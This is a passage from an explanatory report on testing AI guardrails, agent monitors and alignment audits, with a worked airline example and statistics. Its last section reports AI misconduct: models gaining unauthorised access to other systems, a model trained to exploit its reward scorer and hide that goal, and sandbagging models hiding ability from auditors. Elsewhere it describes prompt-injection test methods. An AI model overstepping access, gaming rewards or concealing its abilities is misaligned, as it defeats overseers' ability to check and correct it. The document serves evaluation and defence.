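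MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, grades language models with its AILuminate benchmark instead of issuing certificates. The first full version, from December 2024, graded models from "poor" to "excellent" on 12 kinds of hazard. It is a held-out test because MLCommons keeps its 12,000 prompts secret. But a refusal counts as a safe answer, so a model that refused every request would get the top grade. The grades apply only to the model or system that MLCommons tested, not to a guardrail that someone adds later.

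| Scheme | Issuer | Who pays | What the checks cover | How often | What outsiders can see | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier, such as Britain's BSI | The certified company | Policies, records, interviews | Yearly | The certificate and its scope, on request | After three years |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | The certified company | Controls around one agent, and attacks on it | Controls yearly, attacks every three months | The standard; reports if the company shares them | After a year, unless renewed |
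| HITRUST AI security | HITRUST | The certified company | Security controls around an AI system | Every one or two years | The report, if the company shares it | After one or two years |
| STAR for AI, level 1 | None (self-assessment) | The company itself | The company's own answers | Yearly | The answers, in a public registry | When the yearly update is missing |
| AILuminate | MLCommons (a grade, not a certificate) | Mainly MLCommons' members | A model's answers to hidden prompts | With new versions | Grades for each model | No expiry date |

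The safety-testing company UL also sells a certificate for AI products under its own document, UL 3115. According to AI CERTS's *UL 3115*, the certificate lasts three years and includes yearly surveillance.

### Where the EU's standards stand

The EU's AI Act gives legal weight to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. If a company's high-risk AI system conforms to one, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

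The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one and were still developing the rest, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The published standard, EN 18286, covers a provider's quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and entry into force to 14 October. So the EU has also started with how a company works rather than how well its product performs.

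To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well, and to leave any comments for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. A flaw that critics report in a draft may therefore remain in the first edition. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

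Partly because of the delay, EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must show that it meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider does this without an outside body.

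A standalone guardrail probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The high-risk category covers listed uses and safety components of certain products, and filtering messages to an airline's refund assistant is neither. A filter could be high-risk if a vendor sold it as a safety component for a medical device or a power grid, although the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity in critical infrastructure.

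More often, a guardrail will be one part of another company's high-risk system. If a company builds a hiring tool that includes a guardrail, it has to assess the whole tool and state the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use. It also needs a written agreement with the guardrail's vendor about the information and technical access it will get. Such a buyer has a good legal reason to ask for the guardrail's error rates, even though the vendor needs no certificate.

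### Britain's plan and Singapore's pilot

Britain and Singapore have both concentrated on the people who do the testing. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledged that customers struggle to judge the quality of assurance firms. It proposed a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and guidance on the information companies should give assessors. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The government saw more promise in certifying individual professionals than in accrediting firms' services, because the technical standards for those services were still immature. Starting with assessors is reasonable, but they will still need good tests to use.

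Singapore tried the tests out. In early 2025 its AI Verify Foundation and its media and technology regulator paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested real applications, such as hospital and banking tools, instead of models on their own. The pilot's report, from May 2025, has four main findings:

- The risks that mattered depended on the application, so testers had to decide with each organisation what to measure.
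- Hardly anyone had suitable test data at the start. Testers often had to create cases, including attacks and unusual requests.
- Checking only the final answer was often not enough. In an application with several steps, testers also had to examine what happened in between.
- Testers relied on language models to grade answers, because people couldn't grade so many. These graders needed careful instructions and human checks.

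These findings come from the testers' experience, not a controlled comparison, so they don't show which methods find the most faults. But they suggest that a certificate based on one standard set of prompts would miss much of what matters to a particular buyer. For the airline, a tester would need refund requests phrased as its customers would phrase them, and would have to check the payment call as well as the reply. Singapore followed the pilot with a permanent testing programme, which doesn't certify the applications either.

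### A vendor says "ISO 42001 certified"

Suppose the airline is considering a guardrail whose website displays the words "ISO 42001 certified". The airline should first ask for the certificate, which some companies already offer. According to ConductAtlas (2026), Cursor, a coding tool with AI agents, added ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 to its list of certifications in August 2026 and provides the documents on request.

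The certificate names a legal entity, a scope and a certifier. Suppose the scope is "the use of AI in customer support" at the vendor's London office. Any organisation that uses AI can apply for ISO 42001 certification, so the certificate would be genuine but would not cover the guardrail. If a larger firm has recently bought the vendor, the certificate may belong to a different part of the group. The airline can confirm the certificate's status and scope with the certifier, and ask the national accreditation body whether the certifier is accredited for ISO 42001.

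Now suppose that the scope does include developing the guardrail, and that the certifier is accredited. The airline may infer that:

- an outside auditor found that the vendor's management of AI met the standard at the time of the audit
- the vendor has assigned responsibility for the guardrail and has a process for assessing its risks
- the vendor has procedures for handling problems and reviewing its own work
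- the auditor saw evidence, at least in a sample, that staff follow these procedures.

It may not infer that:

- the guardrail detects any particular share of attacks, or raises few false alarms
- the auditor tested the guardrail or chose the vendor's test cases
- the version now on sale is the one that existed during the audit
- the guardrail will suit the airline's own traffic and settings
- the product complies with the AI Act.

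Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not let a client use its mark in a way that suggests the product itself conforms. On the website, "Our company is ISO 42001 certified" may be accurate, but a badge beside the guardrail's name, or the phrase "certified guardrail", is misleading. The airline can report this to the certifier, which must act on misuse of its mark.

The certificate is most useful as a reason to ask the vendor for test evidence. A vendor with a certified process for developing its guardrail should have recent test results and written test criteria, unless it justified leaving that control out. The airline can ask for both, along with the test cases, settings and version they apply to. If the vendor's criterion is a 50% detection rate, the airline will learn more from that than from the certificate.

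## How should a buyer test a guardrail before and after purchase?

The airline from the earlier example wants a guardrail for its refund assistant. Public tests can help it choose a shortlist, but they can't predict how a product will handle the airline's own customers. The airline can find out in a few weeks with its own test, if the trial agreement allows one.

### List the harms and set the limits

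The airline starts by writing down what could go wrong, where the problem would enter and what it would cost:

| Harm | Where it enters | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a customer's letter trigger an undeserved refund | Uploaded documents | $300 each |
| The assistant reveals another passenger's booking | Tool outputs and answers | Possibly a fine and a duty to notify |
| The assistant promises a refund that the rules don't allow | Answers | $300 each |
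| The assistant writes something offensive | Answers | Embarrassment |

OWASP's *AI security testing* advises companies to leave out attacks whose success they could tolerate and to adapt the rest to their own business. A car dealership, for example, would test whether users can get its chatbot to quote prices.

Next comes an estimate of the traffic. Suppose the guardrail screens a million requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. A product with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would give these results:

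| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts, or 8.7%, are real. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

share of alerts that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

At two minutes per alert, checking every alert would take 365 hours a day, or about 46 full-time staff. Perfect detection would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%.

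Nobody knows the exact base rate, so the airline should repeat the calculation for a plausible range, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends. If 1% of requests were harmful, 49% of alerts would be real, but fewer than 1% of alerts would be real if only 0.01% of requests were harmful. The same paper suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. For example, the airline could run its strictest filter only on conversations that are about to trigger a payment.

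A false-positive rate of 1% may also be optimistic. *PGuard* (2026) reports that the guardrails it introduces blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic on average, and that two versions of Qwen3Guard blocked more. On traffic that included images, the PGuard models blocked at most 0.6%. At a 4% false-positive rate, only 2.3% of the airline's alerts would be real.

The airline can use these numbers to set limits. Suppose that checking an alert costs $1, and that without a guardrail the model resists 950 of the 1,000 daily attacks and the other 50 each win a $300 refund. A guardrail that stopped 95% of the successful attacks would save $14,250 a day. Checking 10,940 alerts would cost $10,940, leaving the airline $3,310 a day ahead before the licence fee and the cost of annoying honest customers. At a 4% false-positive rate, checking would cost $40,910, and the airline would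 be better off without the product. Before those other costs, the airline would break even at a false-positive rate of about 1.3%.

The airline should write down its limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, people who already like one of the products will find reasons to excuse a bad score.

### Fix the version and settings

The results apply only to the configuration the airline tested, so the airline should record the product version, the policy, the sensitivity level, the blocking threshold and what the assistant does with a flagged message. OWASP recommends testing with the same model versions, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and sending attacks through the whole system so that the test covers every filter.

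If a hosted product has no visible version number, the airline can run the same 50 cases several times on the first day and again on the last. If the verdicts differ more between the two days than they did within the first day, the vendor has probably updated the product.

Buyers should let vendors recommend settings, using practice cases that are not in the test. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on the data that an AI agent's tools return, partly in a simulated airline and shop. One detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of each text. It flagged 85.6% of the harmless tool outputs when Liu labelled them "other", but only 4.4% when Liu labelled them as tool results. A buyer who missed that setting would have rejected Sheltron for false alarms that the correct label mostly prevents.

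### Build a held-out test set

The harmless cases should come from the airline's own traffic. A random sample from the logs works well if it covers different seasons and at least one day of mass cancellations, when customers write longer and angrier messages. Staff should replace names and booking numbers with invented ones in the same format, because the format alone can set off a filter.

Other people's harmless text is a poor substitute for the buyer's own. In Liu's tests, a detector from ProtectAI flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in the simulated airline and shop. PIGuard scored the message "Password updated." as almost certainly an attack.

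Harmless cases that staff make up have a similar problem. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors that scored almost perfectly on held-out data similar to their training data, yet one blocked about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public sources. Adding tricky harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar hand-made prompts, but many remained on the public ones. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts to provoke false alarms, so a third is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

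Difficult harmless cases, like those in SecureIQLab's plan, are still useful if the airline reports their results separately. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless agent runs and 38.7% of difficult ones. A tester could get almost any false-positive rate between those two figures by changing the mix of ordinary and difficult runs.

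The airline will have to write most of the harmful cases. Its fraud team knows what dishonest customers try, and past incidents supply more examples. Several people should write the cases, because one person tends to repeat the same few ideas. If they use an AI model to help, it should be unrelated to any product in the test.

For injections hidden in documents and tool outputs, the airline can borrow Liu's method:

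1. Run ordinary refunds in a copy of the booking system and record everything the tools return. These outputs are harmless, because the copy contains only clean data.
2. Plant an instruction in a field that a customer could fill in.
3. Run the same tool calls again.
4. Label an output as harmful if it differs from the first run.

Buyers can add public attack collections to their tests for convenience, but shouldn't base the purchase on them. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in one public benchmark and 2.1% in another. Its published training data included more than 1,100 texts from the first benchmark, although not the attacks in Liu's main test.

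The vendor of a hosted product can see every case the airline sends, so those cases are no longer held out. The airline should therefore hold back half of its harmful cases for later tests.

### Label the cases blind

Two people should label each case separately, using written rules and without seeing any product's result. A third person should settle disagreements. People who know a product's result tend to agree with it, especially in borderline cases.

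A random sample of 10,000 real requests will contain about ten harmful ones. If the airline assumed that the whole sample was harmless, even a perfect guardrail would seem to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%. To avoid this error without reading all 10,000 requests, the labellers can read every request that at least one product flagged, mixed with an equal number that none flagged, so that they don't know which were flagged.

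### How many cases are enough?

A test shows how a product performed on the cases in the test, but the buyer wants to know how it will perform on similar cases. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain, because a different sample of cases would have given a different score.

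#### Comparing two products

Suppose one guardrail really detects 95% of attacks and another 90%. The airline wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference (statisticians call this 80% power), and at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference between two equally good products. The number of harmful cases each product needs is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*d*₁(1 − *d*₁) + *d*₂(1 − *d*₂)] / (*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

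where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the detection rates and 7.85 comes from the two chances the airline chose. The result is 432, and a slightly more exact formula gives 435. Larger differences are much easier to detect, and about 75 cases are enough to tell 95% from 80%.

These numbers apply when the airline tests each product on different cases. If it tests both on the same cases, only those on which the products disagree help show which is better. When they disagree on 8% of the cases, about 250 cases are enough. When the better product catches everything the worse one does, about 155 are enough. If their misses are unrelated, sharing the cases doesn't reduce the number each product needs, but the airline still has to write only one set.

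#### When a product makes no mistakes

A product with a perfect test score can still miss attacks. If it misses a share *p* of attacks, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, about 3/*n*. That limit is about 3% with 100 cases, and the airline would need about 3,000 cases to lower it to 0.1%.

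The same rule applies to false alarms. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports that a guardrail flagged none of 110 harmless cases, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 2.7%. *BACGUARD* (2026) reports no blocks in 1,732 harmless requests and uses a slightly more cautious formula to give an upper limit of 0.22%. At the airline's volume, even 0.22% would mean about 2,200 false alarms a day.

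The usual margin-of-error formula gives zero for any perfect score, even 20 out of 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred cases. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) and Wilson intervals, available in most statistics software, work better for small tests.

#### Why near-duplicates overstate certainty

Suppose the airline writes 29 attacks and has a language model reword them to make 15 versions of each. The resulting 435 cases give much less information than 435 separate attacks would. A guardrail that misses one version of an attack will probably miss several of the others, so the score depends heavily on which 29 attacks the staff thought of.

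Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this:

effective number of cases = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of versions of each attack, and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 15 versions of each attack, the 435 cases provide about as much information as 54 independent cases if *ρ* is 0.5, and as much as 29 if *ρ* is 1.

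Running a case five times shows whether the product's verdict is stable, but it still counts as one case. Adding cases from new sources helps more than adding cases from the same source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual corrections understate the uncertainty when a test draws on only a few sources. If all the attacks come from one source, no calculation can show how different the result would have been with another.

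### Compare the product with cheaper options

The airline should first run the harmful cases without a guardrail and count how many cause harm. If the assistant's own model and the refund limit already stop 95% of them, the guardrail can only help with the remaining 5%. The airline should then check whether the guardrail catches those cases. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the attacks that two widely used detectors missed worked 39% to 44% of the time, and the ones they caught would have worked 37% to 46% of the time, so the detectors were no better at catching attacks that would work than attacks that would fail.

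The second comparison is with a cheap general-purpose model given a short instruction to judge each request. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a test of filters for confidential data, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in 93.5% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Ministral 8B was right in 92.1% and typically took about a third of a second. A specialised model did better than both but was slower than the other hosted models.

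General models are not always good enough. In Liu's tests, two small ones caught 54% to 78% of injections in tool outputs at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best specialised detector caught 82% on one benchmark and 100% on the other. But most of the older specialised detectors caught fewer than 30% on at least one of the two benchmarks. A free guardrail that did well in Waibl and colleagues' comparison makes a good third baseline.

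### Measure errors, delay and cost together

A guardrail may check the message, the letter, the booking record and the answer for a single refund. With five independent checks, each with a 1% false-positive rate, 4.9% of honest refunds would trigger at least one false alarm. The airline should therefore count blocked refunds as well as blocked messages. In one of Liu's benchmarks, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, and those flags would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

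Delays add up in the same way, and averages hide the longest ones. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) describes a laptop test in which a small open-source detector typically took 45 milliseconds per request, but the slowest 5% of requests took at least 294. The airline should measure delay during its busiest hour, with messages of realistic length.

At a million requests a day, every 10 cents in guardrail fees per 1,000 requests adds $36,500 a year. For most products, the time staff spend on false alarms will probably cost more than the fees.

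### Have people attack it

The airline also needs adaptive testing, which requires written permission from the vendor and from whoever hosts the model. The testers should work on a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money.

Kaur points out that an expert who tries 100 attacks, each based on the result of the last, has run only one trial. To get a second trial, the airline needs a different tester who starts from scratch. If five such testers all fail to get a fraudulent refund, the result is still consistent with a 45% chance that the next one succeeds.

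A few good testers can provide more evidence than this suggests, if the airline knows how good they are. In Kaur's illustration, testers beat unsafe systems 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. One failed attempt by such a tester multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. A fixed test would need thousands of prompts to provide as much evidence about a rare failure. To find out whether its testers are that good, the airline can first have them attack a guardrail with a known weakness. If they can't beat it, their failure to beat the new product is little evidence that the product is safe.

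The airline should set the testing budget in advance, for example three testers for two days each, and use the same budget for every product. The most useful results are how many testers succeeded, how long they took and how much harm they could have done. Companies without their own red team can hire one. In Singapore, AI Verify Foundation has started a programme to accredit firms that do this work, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

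### Check languages, tool calls and outages

A guardrail that works well in English may do worse in the airline's other languages. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports that guardrails gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi. They also approved statements about things they could not check, such as whether a charity existed. In *PolicyGuard*, the filter missed some confidential texts in languages other than Korean and some whose sensitivity only became clear from earlier messages. Native speakers should translate a shared set of cases, including some that unfold over several messages, so that the airline can compare the verdicts across languages.

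Buyers should test tool calls separately, without the language model. OWASP recommends sending forged calls straight to the system that authorises them. If an airline's payment system accepts a $5,000 refund on a $200 ticket, the airline has a serious problem that no filter will reliably fix. The payment system itself should enforce the refund limit, because a limit that exists only in the model's instructions may fail when the guardrail misses an attack.

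The airline should then switch the guardrail off, slow it down and make it return errors. As Datadog's sample code showed, an assistant may continue without protection when its guardrail fails. Microsoft advises developers who use its content filter to check the result for errors, because a response can look approved even if the filter never ran. A reasonable rule for an airline is that the assistant can answer questions while the guardrail is down but can't send money.

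### Run it in log-only mode, then decide

In log-only mode, the guardrail records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Running it this way on live traffic for two to four weeks gives the best estimate of false alarms and delay. Staff don't have to read every alert. In the example above, they would find about 17 real alerts in a random sample of 200 and could estimate the false-positive rate from the rest.

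The airline will learn little about detection from log-only mode, so it should also mix some of its own attacks into the ordinary traffic through a test account. The vendor shouldn't be able to recognise the account as a tester's, because it could then make the product perform differently under test, as Qihoo 360 did with its special test version. The assistant's existing protections should stay on throughout.

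The decision is simple if the airline has already written down its limits. Suppose it requires a detection rate above 90% and a false-positive rate below 1%, and wants the whole 95% interval to meet each limit. The product must then catch at least 404 of 435 harmful cases and flag no more than 80 of 10,000 harmless ones. A product that caught 395 would score 91%, but its true detection rate could easily be below 90%.

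The airline should also agree in advance what to do about unclear results. It could test more cases, negotiate a shorter contract or choose the cheapest product that nearly passed. If no product beats the general model by enough to justify its price, the airline shouldn't buy one.

### Keep testing after the purchase

Running a small fixed set of cases every day quickly shows whether the product's behaviour has changed. The set won't remain a reliable measure of the product's quality for long, because the vendor may start to tune on those cases, deliberately or not. The airline should therefore test with some of its held-back cases after a major update, and add new cases as attackers change their methods.

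The airline will also want to know how many real attacks get through, but it won't find out by reading a random sample of approved requests. In the example, 50 of the 989,060 approved requests are attacks, so someone who read 10,000 at random would find half an attack on average. Privacy rules may also forbid staff to read the requests.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) offers a partial solution. The three Microsoft researchers used a second model to predict, from each input and the guardrail's verdict, whether the verdict was right. No human reads the input, and the second model needs no access to the guardrail's internals. It learns from labelled examples in other data sets.

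They tested this with three open guardrails and 13 public data sets, always using a data set that the second model had not been trained on. Qwen3Guard's verdicts were right 68% of the time, averaged over the data sets, so assuming that every verdict was right would also be correct 68% of the time. The best version of the second model correctly judged whether a verdict was right 79% of the time. For a weaker guardrail, the corresponding figures were 58% and 84%.

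The method ranks verdicts better than it counts errors. The models that gave a probability for each verdict were off by 20 percentage points or more on average, so adding up those probabilities would give a badly wrong error rate. But verdicts that the second model doubted were wrong more often. Faulkner and colleagues suggest accepting the verdicts with high scores and sending the doubtful ones to a stronger automated check. If the privacy rules allow, the airline could also ask affected customers for permission to read some of the doubtful cases.

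The second model will probably help less on the airline's traffic, for two reasons. First, it helped least with the better guardrails, and even those missed nearly half of the harmful inputs in these data sets. Second, almost all of the airline's requests are harmless, and the only entirely harmless data set was among the few where the second model didn't improve the weaker guardrail's results. The researchers also didn't test any commercial products.

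Some privacy rules prohibit even other models from reading the input. For these cases, the researchers tried a version that uses a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each text. With errors limited to 10% of accepted verdicts, it could accept 14% of one guardrail's verdicts and under 2% of the other two's, so it isn't yet much use.

### Put the tests into the contract

The airline has the most influence before it signs. Three kinds of terms matter most.

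**Test rights.** The contract should allow the airline and its contractors to test the product at any time, including with adaptive attacks, and to share the results with auditors, regulators and other customers. It should forbid the vendor from training or tuning on the test cases. The airline may have to negotiate changes to standard terms like those of Palo Alto Networks and AWS. A vendor can reasonably ask for notice of adaptive tests and for time to fix a serious flaw before anyone publishes it.

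**Change notices.** The vendor should announce changes to the model, the default thresholds or the blocked categories perhaps two weeks ahead, and keep the old version running in the meantime so that the airline can compare it with the new one. Same-day notice is enough for urgent fixes, because waiting would leave customers exposed.

The airline should ask the vendor to guarantee a detection rate and a false-positive rate at the airline's own settings. It should also ask for the right to a refund and an early exit if a retest shows the product falls short.

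The refund clause has to allow for chance. A product that detects exactly 90% of attacks would score below 90% in about half of all tests. With 435 independent cases, the contract could grant a refund if the product detects 380 or fewer. A product with a true detection rate of 90% would score that low only about 4% of the time.

Vendors can't guarantee detection of attacks nobody has invented yet, so the guarantee could cover the types of attack known when the contract is signed, with the buyer's right to leave early covering the rest. The parties should also name a laboratory to repeat any disputed test.

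### What a small buyer can skip

A travel agency that gets 300 customer messages a day can get by with much less testing. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would get about three false alarms a day, and the owner can look at each one. It doesn't need 435 harmful cases, paid red teamers or a second model to check the guardrail's decisions. It probably can't negotiate the contract, so it should pay monthly and be ready to switch.

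About 50 harmful cases and a few hundred real, harmless messages are enough to reject a bad product. If a guardrail catches 45 of the 50, its true detection rate is probably between 79% and 96%. A test this size can rule out a product that catches only half of the attacks, but it can't distinguish between two good products.

Free tools reduce the work further. Red Hat's article explains how to run a guardrail test on a laptop with EvalHub, an open-source program. In the test, a simple list of text patterns blocked 17% of the attacks, while a small open-source detector blocked 82% and wrongly blocked about 2% of the harmless prompts. Testing the detector took just under three minutes. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has published voluntary guidance for companies that test their own applications. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*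 (2026) covers invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts.

The agency should still run the outage test, try the guardrail in log-only mode for a week or two, and limit what the assistant can do. If the assistant can't issue refunds or see other customers' bookings, most of the expensive harms on the airline's list can't happen, and a free guardrail may be all the agency needs.

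## How can claims about agent monitors, red-teaming services and alignment audits be tested?

The airline can test a guardrail by sending it labelled messages and counting the errors. Agent monitors, red teams and alignment audits are harder to test because they look for problems that nobody has labelled yet. A monitor may have to pick out one harmful job among thousands of ordinary ones. A red team has to find weaknesses the airline doesn't know about, and an alignment auditor looks for goals or habits that the model's developer may have missed.

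Even developers struggle to identify every true case. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, using an AI agent because there were so many. In August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

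A report with no findings can mean that the system is safe or that the examiner is poor at finding faults. Suppose half of all systems have a serious hidden fault and the examiner never raises a false alarm. If the examiner finds 80% of the faults, 17% of the systems that pass will be faulty. If the examiner finds only 20%, that share rises to 44%.

### Planting known faults

The best available solution is to try the examiner on systems whose faults the tester already knows:

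1. The tester makes several copies of a system and plants a hidden fault in some of them.
2. The other copies stay clean, perhaps with a few harmless oddities.
3. The examiner gets all the copies, with the access and time a paying customer would provide, and doesn't know how many are faulty.
4. The tester counts the planted faults the examiner found and the clean copies the examiner wrongly flagged.

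This produces a detection rate and a false-positive rate, as in a guardrail test.

The airline can test an agent monitor by planting faults in recordings of ordinary refund jobs. It alters some recordings so that the assistant pays $5,000 on a $200 ticket or opens another passenger's booking, then plays them all to the monitor. The airline should count jobs rather than alerts, since a monitor that raises five alerts about one bad refund has caught only one. It should also note when each alert arrives, because an alert is much less useful after the money has gone. If the vendor claims that the monitor can block actions, the airline has to test that on a running copy of the assistant.

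AI companies, governments and outside testers already use AI models as monitors. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests also using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

### Blind audits of AI models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested alignment audits with a planted fault. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that goal. Three of four teams who didn't know the goal found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), so auditors can evidently find a fault that a model has learned to hide. But four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and the test couldn't measure false alarms because it included no clean models.

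#### Scoring audit tools on 56 models

Human teams are expensive, and a team that has seen the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator and tested it on 56 versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some constantly flattered the user, while others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

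The researchers compared 13 set-ups. The investigator could chat with the model in all of them, and most also added one other tool. The investigator examined each model 16 times per set-up and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Investigator's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model that writes many varied text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
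| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated audit program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the investigator less effective. Pushing models towards honesty often produced false admissions of faults, and the investigator wasted time following them up. Petri's summaries helped it find some behaviours but distracted it from others that plain chat would have revealed. A vendor's demonstration that its tool produces relevant clues is therefore weak evidence that the tool helps, and buyers have to test it with the people or AI agents who will use it.

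The way the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. With the best tool for the easiest group, it succeeded 86.6% of the time. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise an 87% success rate for a tool that adds almost nothing on the hardest models.

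Sheshadri and colleagues' scores also make the investigator look better than it is in one respect. All 56 models had a planted behaviour and at most one of the investigator's ten guesses could match it, so a customer would have had at least nine other suspicions to check. The researchers note that some of these may have been correct, because the original model had quirks of its own.

#### An audit with clean models

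The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) included benign models in a blind audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which hid some of their ability in tests, and three were benign. The team also gave some models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

A second team of three or four people had 160 working hours in total to find the sandbaggers. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three benign models, so their detection rate was 50% and their false-positive rate 100%. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only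 two of the five models correctly.

Training on a single correct example was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full ability, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This training may be enough for a developer who only wants the model's full ability, but an auditor who has to say whether the model was concealing something still needs a way to tell sandbagging models from benign ones.

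The first team designed the models to defeat the auditors, so the test was deliberately hard. In an easier trial game, the auditors did better and missed only one sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team of auditors can't establish a detection rate. But the false alarms are still serious, because a developer who trusted that audit might have delayed three sound models.

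### Are planted faults realistic?

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), examined 33 models with planted facts, habits or secrets. The researchers compared each model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on unrelated web text before and after the planting. The differences revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they pointed to words such as "culinary".

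An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. The shortcut also requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour was planted, which an outside auditor often won't have.

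Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared models that showed a planted behaviour equally often but had learned it through different training. Some had lost general abilities. One kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation, and others answered only "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked for their reasons got none. Across 19 models, one common tool for reading activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

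The objection is therefore sound, but testers can't use it to predict whether a given test will be too easy or too hard. They can reduce the problem by planting the same fault in several ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and checking that the altered model otherwise behaves normally. Wang and colleagues also recommend blending the altered model with the original, which preserves more of the model's abilities.

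Another remedy is to test the tool on natural faults that people have already found. AISI uses a monitor to look for cheating in its tests of AI models. To estimate how much the monitor missed, AISI ran it on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand. These examples are realistic, but people may have found them because they were obvious, and the monitor may miss more of the subtle ones. AISI therefore treats the monitor's counts as minimum figures.

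If a planted fault is easier to find than natural ones, an examiner who misses it has clearly failed, but one who finds it has passed only a minimum test. If someone designed the fault to defeat auditors, finding it is stronger evidence of skill, and missing it is not a clear failure. Buyers should therefore ask who planted the faults, how, and for what purpose.

### Does the detector respond to the right thing?

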